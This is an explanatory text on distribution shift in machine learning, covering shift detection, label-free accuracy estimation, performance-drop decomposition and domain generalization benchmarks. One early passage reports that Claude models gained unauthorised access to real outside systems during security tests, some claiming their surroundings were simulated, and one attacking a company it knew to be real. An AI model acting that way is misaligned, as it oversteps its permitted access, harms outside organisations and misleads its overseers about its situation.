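Sometimes the training data fit more than one goal. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Seeking lines and seeking yellow objects were both consistent with the training data, so only the developers could say which goal they had meant. These experiments used small agents in simple games and do not show how often language-model agents make the same kind of mistake.

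In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, in some cases while maintaining that everything around them was simulated. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly.

Anthropic described distribution shift as a possible contributing factor but found no single root cause. Many of the training environments were simulations, which may have biased the models towards assuming that they were in another simulation. However, one model recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. A developer could test the explanation by training two versions of a model that differ only in how many of their training environments are simulated, then comparing how they behave when there is mixed evidence about whether they are in a simulation.

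## Detecting the loss and tracing its cause

Researchers could measure most of the losses described so far because they had labelled data from the new context. An organisation that has just installed a model often has only unlabelled inputs and the model's answers. It can use these to test whether the inputs have changed and, under some assumptions, to estimate how accurate the model still is, but it usually needs labels to find the cause of a drop.

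### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test compares inputs from the source domain with inputs from the target domain. It gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same distribution. A low probability, often below 5%, is treated as a sign that the distributions differ.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for comparing a single number, such as an image's brightness, across domains. At every brightness level, it compares the share of source images at or below that level with the share of target images, and takes the largest gap. With 100 images from each domain, a gap of about 19 percentage points is significant at the 5% level, while with 10,000 from each, about 2 points is enough.

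An image contains thousands of numbers, so *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of summarising images before testing for differences between source and target. The best method overall ran both sets of images through the classifier already in use and applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the predicted probabilities for each class. Ten classes meant ten tests and ten chances of a false alarm, so the method raised an alarm only if at least one test gave a p-value below 0.005.

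Another method is to train a domain classifier, a second model that predicts which domain an input came from:

1. Take equal numbers of inputs from both domains and label each with its domain.
2. Train the classifier on half of them.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
4. Raise an alarm if the accuracy differs from 50% by more than chance would explain. With 100 inputs in the second half, this takes more than 60% correct answers, and with 10,000 about 51%.

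Rabanser and colleagues tried both methods on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They simulated many shifts, for instance by adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected.

| Images from the target | Tests on the classifier's outputs | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 21% |
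| 1,000 | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 67% |

The size of the shift mattered as much as the number of images. With 200 images, the tests on the classifier's outputs detected 83% of large shifts but only 18% of small ones. Removing examples of one class, which is a form of label shift, was especially hard to detect. The tests found it 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% with 10,000.

A domain classifier needs more data but also helps explain the change, because people can look at the inputs it most confidently assigns to the target. Rabanser and colleagues used this method to find an unexpected difference between the standard training and test images of the handwritten digits. Many of the most distinctive test images were sixes, and sixes leaned slightly further to the right in the training images.

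That difference was harmless, and so was a much larger one in a set of photographs of rotating objects. The source images covered one half of the rotation and the target images covered the other. The tests detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

A change in the inputs can even improve performance. In the two-site example, moving the model to a site with only day images would raise its accuracy from 88% to 95%. Two-sample tests measure how different the inputs are, which is a poor guide to how much performance the model has lost.

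### Scoring single inputs

A car or drone may have to react to one strange input before it has collected hundreds. An out-of-distribution score rates how unfamiliar a single input is. One simple score is the model's highest class probability, on the assumption that the model is less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, relative to how much the training features vary.

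*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested such scores on aerial photographs. A classifier trained on one dataset fell from 98.2% to 84.4% accuracy when moved to another with matching classes. Six scores separated the new images from familiar ones with an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.77. Thresholds that flagged 95% of the new images would also have flagged between 83% and 88% of the familiar ones.

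Such a detector would be almost useless for finding rare problems. If 10 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar and the detector flags 95% of those and 83% of the rest, just over 1% of the images it flags are unfamiliar.

Tests on groups of images worked much better. The Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift at a high rate with only 16 images, although other tests needed more. Groups help because averaging reduces noise. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.73 means that the averages for familiar and new images are about 0.87 standard deviations apart. Averaging over 64 independent images makes each curve eight times narrower, so the same gap becomes about seven standard deviations. The benefit is smaller in practice because consecutive drone images often show nearly the same scene. The study also measures group tests by the share of shifted groups they detect, which leaves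 out false alarms.

In the comparison, computing a single-input score took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image, depending on the method. A group test also requires time to collect the images, which is about a minute for 64 images arriving at one per second.

In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) developed a different single-input score for models that predict where other road users will go. The model's prediction error would be a natural warning sign, but the car cannot measure it until those road users have moved. They therefore trained an extra network to predict the second half of the movement already observed from the first half. The score is the size of the gradient of the extra network's error, meaning how strongly that network's internal values would have to change to fit the observed second half.

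On a dataset whose test drives included new cities and new kinds of bad weather, this score had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the best earlier method and 0.5 for chance. Using the error instead of its gradient gave 0.51. In another test, De Vita and colleagues removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the training data, and the score detected the missing behaviour with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.79. At these AUCs, a threshold that caught most unfamiliar situations would probably still raise many false alarms.

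### A large change without a loss

Detecting a change in the data does not establish whether it harms performance, as a study of tumour detection shows. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a model pretrained on 1.6 million captioned pathology images, on small pieces of tissue images from five hospital sites. Three sites had the same type of scanner and served as the reference. The other two had different scanners, one made by Hamamatsu and one by Philips.

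The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new site and measured how far they differed from the reference data. By two common measures, these batches differed about 25 times as much as random batches of the reference data did. By the Mahalanobis distance, they differed about 130 times as much at the Hamamatsu site and 270 times as much at the Philips site. These multiples are high partly because random batches of 5,000 images differ so little from the data they come from.

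At the Hamamatsu site, the AUC for recognising tumours fell by about 0.25. At the Philips site, where the inputs had changed at least as much, it rose slightly. (An old threshold might still not have suited the Philips site.)

Guan and Zhou then looked for a better warning sign in the model's outputs. Their index is twice the average distance between the predicted tumour probability and 0.5, so a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.8 and one of 0.53 contributes 0.06. The index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 in every batch from the Hamamatsu site and rose by about 0.09 to 0.12 in every batch from the Philips site, which matches the changes in AUC.

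However, all 40 batches came from two sites, and an index that moved up or down at random from one site to the next would have matched both one time in four. Every batch also contained tumours in exactly half of its images, but a change in a hospital's share of tumours could by itself move the index. The index is a plausible warning sign, but Guan and Zhou have not tested it on enough sites to establish how often it fails.

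### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A model's confidence can also be used to estimate its accuracy, because a well-calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. The simplest estimate is the model's highest class probability, averaged over the unlabelled target data.

This estimate is usually too high, because neural networks tend to be overconfident and a shift can make them more so. In logistic regression, for example, a larger input produces a more extreme score even when it contains no more evidence. If a new sensor multiplies the inputs by 1.5, a log-odds of 2 becomes 3, and the predicted probability rises from 88% to 95%. The crop-mapping model described earlier became less confident outside the growing season, but its accuracy fell much further than its confidence.

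Developers can correct the confidence using labelled data from the source domain. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and developers choose the constant so that average confidence matches accuracy. Average thresholded confidence instead estimates target accuracy as the share of target predictions with confidence above a threshold. Developers choose the threshold so that the share of source predictions above it equals the source accuracy. If the model is 90% accurate on source data and 90% of its predictions there have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 75% of its target predictions exceed 0.7, the estimated target accuracy is 75%.

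Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They tested models for small everyday images under 95 artificial corruptions, and a skin-lesion model on seven datasets from other institutions. The table gives the average error of each method's accuracy estimates, in percentage points.

| Method | 10 classes of object | 100 classes of object | Skin lesions |
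|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.5 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Temperature scaling, then threshold | 5.0 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| The same, with separate settings for each class | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Combination of several methods | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Separate settings help because the training data contained many more examples of some classes than of others. A single correction can leave a model overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. The researchers chose the methods in the last row separately for each task, so that row's figures may be somewhat optimistic.

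An average error of four points would be good enough for many decisions, but other measures are harder to estimate. Across the classification tasks, the combined method had an average error of 3.1 points for accuracy, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision. A hospital could therefore get a good estimate of overall accuracy and still have little idea how many cancers the model misses.

Changes in class frequencies are also a problem. When Li and colleagues tested a model only on images from the two rarest classes, the average error was 27.0 points with the standard methods and 21.7 with separate settings for each class. They designed their tool mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a switch to a new scanner, and advise checking a small labelled sample when the shift may be more severe.

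### Comparing the answers of several models

Disagreement between two models also puts an upper limit on their average accuracy. When they give different answers for the same image, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 30% of the target images, their average accuracy can be at most 85%. This limit holds under any shift, but actual accuracy can be much lower, because two models that learned the same shortcut can agree on every image and still be wrong on most of them.

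Agreement-on-the-Line, a 2022 method that Li and colleagues plan to add to their tool, estimates a model's accuracy in the new context without labels from that context. When many models' accuracies in the original and new contexts are plotted against each other, the points often fall along a line. Developers normally need labels from both contexts to find that line, but they can measure how often models agree without any labels. The method assumes that agreement follows the same line as accuracy. If pairs of models that agree on 90% of the original images agree on 75% of the new ones, the method estimates that a model with 90% accuracy on the original images will have 75% accuracy on the new ones. The estimate is unreliable where accuracy does not follow a line, as with the tissue images from an unseen hospital.

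### Why no estimate works for every shift

Every estimate of accuracy made without labels depends on some assumption about the shift, because the correct labels can change while the inputs and the model's outputs stay the same. Suppose two hospitals have identical images but define a disease differently, so a model is right 90% of the time at one and 70% at the other. Any method that uses only the images and outputs will give the same estimate for both hospitals, so it will be wrong by at least 10 percentage points at one of them.

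Better statistics or more unlabelled data cannot remove this error, because the missing information is in the labels. A method can work only for a limited kind of shift. For example, the label-shift correction described earlier assumes that each class looks the same in both contexts. Average thresholded confidence assumes that the number of wrong answers above the threshold still equals the number of right answers below it in the new context. Nobody can confirm either assumption without some labelled target data.

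### Splitting a drop into parts

Once an organisation has enough labelled target data to measure a drop in performance, it can look for the cause. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed a method that splits the drop into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and labels.

Let Rₛ(x) be the model's average error on input x in the source domain, and Rₜ(x) its average error on the same input in the target domain. It is only possible to compare the two on inputs that occur in both domains. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution C, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

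C(x) ∝ Pₛ(x) Pₜ(x) / (Pₛ(x) + Pₜ(x))

The total increase in error is then the sum of three differences:

Eₜ[Rₜ] − Eₛ[Rₛ] = (E_C[Rₛ] − Eₛ[Rₛ]) + E_C[Rₜ − Rₛ] + (Eₜ[Rₜ] − E_C[Rₜ])

Here Eₛ, Eₜ and E_C are averages over inputs from the source, target and shared distributions. The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum is always exact.

In the two-site example, the model is wrong on 5% of day images and 40% of night images, and the share of night images rises from 20% to 80%. The shared distribution is half day and half night. The table breaks down the increase in error, first for that example and then for a second site whose infrared flash also raises the night error to 50%.

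| Part of the increase, in points | Same flash | Different flash |
|---|---|---|
| More of the difficult inputs already common in the source | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| More errors on the same kind of input | 0 | 5 |
| Inputs that were rare in the source | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Total | 21 | 29 |

The flash counts as a changed relation here because each image is described only as "day" or "night". If the description also included the flash, the same 5 points would count as changed inputs. The result therefore depends on which features the analyst supplies.

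A classifier trained to tell source examples from target examples makes the method practical for inputs with many features. With equal amounts of data from both domains, analysts weight each source example by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the probability that it came from the source. This gives the most weight to examples that could have come from either domain.

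Cai and colleagues tried the method on census data, using shifts whose causes they knew. A model trained in West Virginia to predict whether people had a job was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The researchers had left education out of the inputs, although it affects employment and differs between the states. After they added it, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

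Another test used a model trained only on people aged 25 or under. The method correctly attributed most of the performance drop in the general population to inputs missing from the source, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the source included older people but overrepresented young people, more of the drop came from difficult inputs already in the source. Giving the older people more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without any new data.

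The researchers also applied the method to a satellite-image model trained to make its internal features similar in the source and target domains. The performance drop from changed features was smaller than in an ordinary model, but the drop from a changed relation between features and labels was much larger, and the model performed no better overall. A monitoring system that relied only on input tests of those features could therefore have found little change and missed most of the loss.

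The method works poorly when the domains barely overlap. In the cattle-posture study, a classifier using all the sensors could tell the two years apart almost perfectly, so a comparison on shared inputs would have relied on a few atypical minutes of data. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that the division between the two effects of changed inputs is partly arbitrary.

Later work looks for the feature responsible for the loss. Liu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Going Beyond Static*, summarise each patient's measurements over time as averages, trends, variability and other properties. To find the contribution of blood pressure, for example, they compare patients from the two populations who are similar in every other property, and attribute the remaining drop to blood pressure. But that drop also includes the effects of anything the records omit, such as differences in living habits.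 Analysts should therefore compare it with the drop that remains between patients who are similar in every property, including blood pressure.

When labelled data cover several sites or years, analysts can also look for when or where performance drops. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, present software for this. It maps how the inputs differ between periods or hospitals, then trains a model on data from each one and tests it on the others. These are simple models trained by the software itself, so the model in use may behave differently.

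### A 47-point drop in a silver mine

Part of an apparent loss can come from how the model is scored. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to locate a person in an old German silver mine, where satellite navigation doesn't work. A smartphone recorded small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field as its owner walked. The models used these readings to predict one of 95 classes, most of which combined a 25-metre stretch of tunnel with a walking direction.

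The researchers returned 34 months later with a newer phone, carried by someone whose recordings the models had not trained on. They measured precision for each class and averaged the results. For the best type of input, the median score of 63 models fell from 65.6% to 18.7%.

Missing classes caused half of the drop. The researchers could enter only part of the mine, so 53 of the 95 classes could not occur, and each counted as zero in the average. The average over the 42 classes that could occur was 42.2%. Multiplying this by 42/95 gives the original 18.7%, so the missing classes account for 23.5 points.

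Some of the other 23.4 points may have come from imprecise labels. The markers between the stretches had been removed, and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions from plans and landmarks. A correct prediction near a boundary could therefore be marked wrong. Counting neighbouring stretches as correct raised the score by another 21.4 points, to 63.6%, leaving a loss of 2.1 points (the figures are rounded).

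The 2.1-point figure is too optimistic. Random guesses also land in neighbouring stretches, and Platte and colleagues estimate that guessing would produce about half of the gain. The figure also compares a lenient score after 34 months with a strict one from before. If only half of the gain is credited to misplaced markers, the loss is roughly 13 points. The researchers consider only the upper limit of 23.4 points defensible. Because the phone, the person and the date all changed together, the data cannot separate their effects.

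Leaving missing classes out of the score can hide a real fault. Precision for a class is calculated only from predictions of that class, so the score over 42 classes excludes every prediction that placed the user somewhere inaccessible. Models using one type of input scored 35.5% on those classes, about the same as models using several of the alternatives, but they placed the user in an inaccessible part of the mine 41% of the time. Platte and colleagues therefore report the share of such predictions next to the precision.

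The baseline score also matters. In 112 matched sets of models, median precision was 99.2% when the test and training data came from the same recordings, 79.7% when the phone was new, and 53.2% when both the phone and the person were new. A team that used 99.2% as its baseline could wrongly attribute a loss to the passage of time when it was present on the first day.

### False alarms, delays and small labelled samples

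Tests for changes in the inputs are easy to run, but somebody has to investigate every alarm. At the 5% level, a daily test raises about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. A stricter level reduces false alarms but delays the detection of small shifts. Collecting more data makes each test more sensitive, but it may then react to differences that don't matter. With 10,000 images, for example, the test described earlier detects a two-point difference in brightness.

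Labels can show whether a detected change harms the model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target, then measuring the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this meant labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the images. The method quickly reveals a harmful change, but it can overstate the overall loss if only a small share of the inputs has changed.

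A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy under any shift, provided the labels are correct. With 50 labelled cases and an observed accuracy of 67%, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, which is still narrow enough to rule out an accuracy of 88%. Detecting a drop of only three points would take several hundred cases or more.

If the true accuracy is between 70% and 85%, labelling about 50 to 90 random cases estimates it with an average error of 3.9 percentage points, the same as the best label-free estimate for skin lesions in the comparison by Li and colleagues. Labelling a sample is usually the better choice for an organisation that can do it within a few days, because the method doesn't depend on what kind of shift has occurred. Label-free estimates are more useful when labels take months to arrive or the organisation needs a new estimate every day.

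Rare conditions are the hardest case for both approaches. If 1% of patients have a disease, a random sample of 100 patients will include about one who has it, which is far too few to estimate how often the model misses the disease. Label-free estimates were also much less accurate for sensitivity than for overall accuracy. To measure sensitivity well, a hospital would have to seek out confirmed cases of the disease, which can take years.

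## Training for contexts not yet seen

Developers often have no data from the new context when they train a model. Domain generalization means preparing the model for that context in advance. Developers can vary the training data, control how a new site collects its images, or change the quantity that training minimises.

### Collecting varied data

In the cow and deer example, the model followed the background because the background was right more often than the animal's shape (95% versus 80%). The model would follow the shape instead if more than about 23% of the training images came from the new site, where the background is usually wrong. If the developers added images from a site where the background is right 90% of the time, the model would still follow the background, no matter how many they added.

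*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports experiments on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours. The colour predicts the correct label in two environments but the wrong label in a third. Adding a training environment where colour predicted the label as in the first two left accuracy in the third far below the rest. Adding one where the relationship was reversed largely closed the gap. Data from many sites therefore help most when a shortcut such as colour fails at some of them.

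Training models not to rely on shortcuts can also lower their accuracy on other inputs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned image-and-text models on examples of many different shortcuts. Training on more kinds of shortcut raised accuracy on kinds the models had not seen, but lowered it on ordinary images.

### Augmentation and domain randomization

Augmentation makes random changes to the training images and keeps their labels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used random crops, mirror images and colour changes, and turned 10% of the images grey. The paper describes augmentation as removing features, because a model cannot rely on a property that varies at random.

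Augmentation can easily imitate changes in a sensor's gain, offset, noise or sharpness. But it cannot recover the part of a pedestrian that a parked car hid, or show a species nobody photographed. It cannot prepare a model for concept shift either, since it keeps the old labels. It can also remove useful information. Randomising colours might help a model recognise cars under different street lights, but would stop it from judging whether a tomato is ripe.

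The benefits of such training don't always carry over from one task to another. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that training with artificial blur helps on real blurry photographs. It also cites a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

Domain randomization applies the same idea to a simulator. Developers randomly vary settings such as lighting, surface textures and camera position for each training scene, so that the real world may look to the model like one more variation. Varying the camera's height stops a detector from judging distance only by how far below the horizon an object touches the road. Unlike re-rendering old recordings for a new vehicle, domain randomization doesn't require the new camera's exact position. However, it can't add effects missing from the simulator, and the model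 may have to learn a harder task than any single vehicle needs.

### A warehouse that imitates the laboratory

Developers can also try to make the new site's images resemble the training images. In *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this at Amazon on lifts that move goods between floors. The goods rest on forks, and the models had to find forks with misplaced tines.

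The researchers labelled images only in a laboratory. They placed the camera directly in front of the lift, where it captured one fork at a time against the lift's wall, a background they expected to find elsewhere. At the warehouse, software took a picture whenever a fork moved through a chosen part of the frame, so that forks appeared in positions similar to those in the training images. Each model located the parts of a fork, and fixed rules then checked the spacing between them.

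The table gives the laboratory score for locating the parts (mean average precision) and the accuracy of the final decision on 1,089 images from a warehouse called Facility B.

| Model | Laboratory score | Accuracy at Facility B |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 63.4% |
| RTMDet | 95.3% | 3.2% |
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 93.4% |

The two columns measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not give the loss in performance. But a reader could not have predicted from the laboratory scores that one model would work and another would fail almost completely. Liu and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's result to its transformer architecture, but developers usually pretrain it on more varied images than the other two models, which could also explain the result.

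Accuracy and the false-positive rate add up to 100% for every model, so the test images apparently included no faulty forks. A system that never raised an alarm would have scored 100%. Grounding DINO's 93.4% accuracy is therefore evidence that it raised few false alarms, but it doesn't measure whether the model could find faults in the warehouse.

The researchers propose flagging a fork only after two alarms, and calculate that this would cut false alarms to zero. But in their data, each fork had about 54 images and four false alarms, so if the errors are independent, the rule would still flag about 92% of healthy forks over the same number of images.

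The method also depends on camera placement. One of Facility B's two lifts needed a higher camera position, which showed two forks at once. At Facility A, wires blocked the floor, and fisheye cameras could not capture all the parts. The researchers estimated that covering the varied backgrounds there would take over 100,000 training images. They did not compare camera positions at either warehouse, so they could not measure how much the chosen view helped.

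### Minimising the worst group's error

Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimises the average error over all training examples. A rare group can have a high error without affecting the average much. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimises

max over g of R̂(f, g)

where R̂(f, g) is the average error of model f on the training examples in group g.

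In the cow and deer example, one group could be the 95% of training images where the background fits the species, and the other the 5% where it misleads. A model that follows the background is wrong on 0% of the first group and 100% of the second. A model that follows the shape is wrong on 20% of each. Ordinary training leads to the background model because its average error is 5%, compared with 20% for the shape model. Group DRO leads to the shape model because its error on its worst group is 20% instead of 100%.

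*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on three tasks with known shortcuts. For Waterbirds, the researchers pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. In CelebA, models had to recognise hair colour, and few of the blond people were men. In MultiNLI, they had to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words such as "never" were a clue to contradiction. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst group.

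| | Ordinary, full training | Group DRO, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Group DRO did little for two of the tasks after full training, because a large network can learn every training example. The training error is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has nothing to improve. Stopping training early prevents this. A strong penalty on large weights also prevented it in the two image tasks. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was one to three points lower than ordinary training's.

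The method requires someone to identify the shortcut and label the groups in the training data. If the new context is a different mixture of the same groups, the model's average error there cannot exceed its error on the worst group. This limit does not apply to a group missing from training, such as birds photographed on snow.

### Seeking one rule for every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant for new contexts that are not just mixtures of the old ones. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, divide the training data into environments, such as cameras or hospitals. They look for features Φ for which one output layer w is the best choice in all of them:

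minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must minimise Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every environment e

Here Rₑ is the average error in environment e, and w∘Φ is the model that applies w to the features.

Suppose the cow and deer images come from two sites. The background indicates the correct animal 95% of the time at one site and 85% at the other, and the shape does so 80% of the time at both. With logistic regression, the best weight for the background is 2.94 at the first site and 1.73 at the second, so no single pair of weights for the two cues is best at both sites. A model that uses only shape meets the condition, because its best weight is 1.39 at both. Group DRO with the two sites as its groups would still use the background, because following it gives 85% accuracy at the worse site, while following the shape gives only 80%.

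The exact condition is hard to enforce, so the practical version adds a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

The model's output is multiplied by a number w, fixed at 1. If moving w away from 1 would reduce the error in some environment, the slope of that error with respect to w is not zero, and the penalty rises. Developers choose λ, the weight given to the penalty.

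Arjovsky and colleagues introduced Colored MNIST to test invariant risk minimization (IRM). The digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Its colour predicts the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. A model trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while one trained with IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A model trained on grey images, and so unable to use colour, scored 73.0% in the test environment.

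IRM can fail when there are few environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed data in which some features have a stable relation to the label and others have one that changes between environments. For linear models, IRM finds the best rule that uses only the stable features if there are more training environments than dimensions of changing features. Otherwise, its solution uses changing features, even with unlimited data from each environment. Five hospitals might therefore be too few if their scanners, markers, patient positioning and other practices vary in ten independent ways.

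"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that a nonlinear model can nearly satisfy IRM's practical objective and behave almost exactly like the best stable rule in the training environments, yet act like an ordinarily trained model in environments that are different enough. If the changing features point to the wrong label there, the model's accuracy is almost zero. Tests in the training environments could not reveal this problem.

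### WILDS

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets for testing models on changes that occur in practice. Three of them resemble cases described earlier:

- Camelyon17 contains small tissue images from five hospitals. Models look for tumours in images from a hospital missing from the training data.
- iWildCam contains photographs from 323 wildlife cameras. Models identify 182 species (or other categories) at new cameras, and the score is macro-F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones.
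- FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building or land use. Models train on images from before 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 onwards. The score is accuracy in the worst of five world regions.

The table gives scores for ordinary training in familiar and new contexts, and for three specialised methods in new contexts. One of these methods, CORAL, makes the averages and correlations of the model's features similar across training domains.

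| | Ordinary, in-distribution | Ordinary, out-of-distribution | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| FMoW | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

For FMoW, Koh and colleagues tested both ordinarily trained models on the later images, and the in-distribution model had trained on some images from that period. The 16-point gap is therefore not due to the later images being harder. On Camelyon17, scores typically varied by six to eight points between training runs, so the ranking of the methods there is unreliable. But no specialised method came close to closing any of the three gaps, even though iWildCam's training set included images from more than 200 cameras.

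Group DRO helped on one of the ten datasets, which tests whether models recognise toxic comments equally well whichever demographic group the comments mention. It raised the lowest accuracy for any group from 56.0% to 70.0%. The training data included all the groups, which is the situation the method was designed for.

Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large losses for WILDS, so its losses are not typical of all changes of context. They left out several other datasets, including some based on Yelp and Amazon reviews, where real changes caused only modest losses.

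### DomainBed

Many papers had reported that specialised methods beat ordinary training, but they often used different networks and different amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. It covers seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, the wildlife photographs of Beery and colleagues, and sets that mix photographs with drawings. For each dataset, they held out each domain in turn and trained on the others.

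For each method, the researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the one that did best on held-out images from the training domains. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, while the averages for the eight specialised methods ranged from 65.5% (group DRO) to 67.2% (CORAL). Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on four datasets, probably because of a larger network, augmentation and careful tuning.

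The result can depend on how researchers choose settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them using labelled images from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% on Colored MNIST and ordinary training scored 58.5%. When they used only the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%. (These are averages over three test environments, so they are not comparable with the 17.1% and 66.9% above.) A developer with no data from the new context cannot use test-domain images to choose settings.

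Another option is to choose settings on a domain kept out of training. In DomainBed, this did worse than choosing them on the training domains, but in WILDS it did as well or better. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may matter. Holding out one of 200 cameras changes the training set much less than holding out one of three styles of drawing.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Researchers still use both benchmarks. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tests its method on DomainBed and iWildCam, and *FML-bench* (2026) asks AI research agents to beat ordinary training on Colored MNIST. Papers still report gains from new methods, but sometimes under conditions a developer could not reproduce. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports first or second place on DomainBed's real datasets, but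 it chose models using data from the test domain, which a developer would not have for a context not yet seen.

Some methods now beat ordinary training on DomainBed by a wide margin when they start from a model such as CLIP. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues compared them on five DomainBed datasets in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024). They also separated images that the pretrained model already matched well with the right label from those it matched poorly. The table gives accuracy in percent.

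| | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched | Wildlife cameras, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, not fine-tuned | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 | 39.6 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 | 58.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Trained on the target domain too | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 | 92.4 |

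CLIPood averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, much like WiSE-FT, and MIRO keeps the model's features close to the pretrained ones. CLIPood beat ordinary fine-tuning on all five datasets, so consistent gains on this benchmark are now possible. But these methods succeed largely by preserving what the model learned in pretraining. CORAL, which tries to learn what the training domains have in common, still gained nothing.

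The 12.6-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning probably overstates the progress. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings each method's developers recommended, instead of searching equally for each method's best settings as DomainBed does. Ordinary fine-tuning also did worse than the model without fine-tuning, which CLIPood beat by 6.6 points. On the wildlife camera images, even the best method scored 34 points below a model also trained on the target domain.

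Gains on other kinds of data are less certain. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested seven standard strategies for text classifiers on datasets absent from their training. The strategies changed average accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points, while the gap for the main model was 8.4 points. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) still calls true out-of-distribution generalization an open challenge.

### What an average over benchmarks can hide

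Some researchers reply that benchmarks mix different kinds of shift, so the average hides the gains of a method that suits only one of them. In DomainBed, for example, when the researchers chose settings using the test domain, IRM gained 11.7 points on Colored MNIST but only 0.3 points on average across all seven datasets, because it did worse on most of the others.

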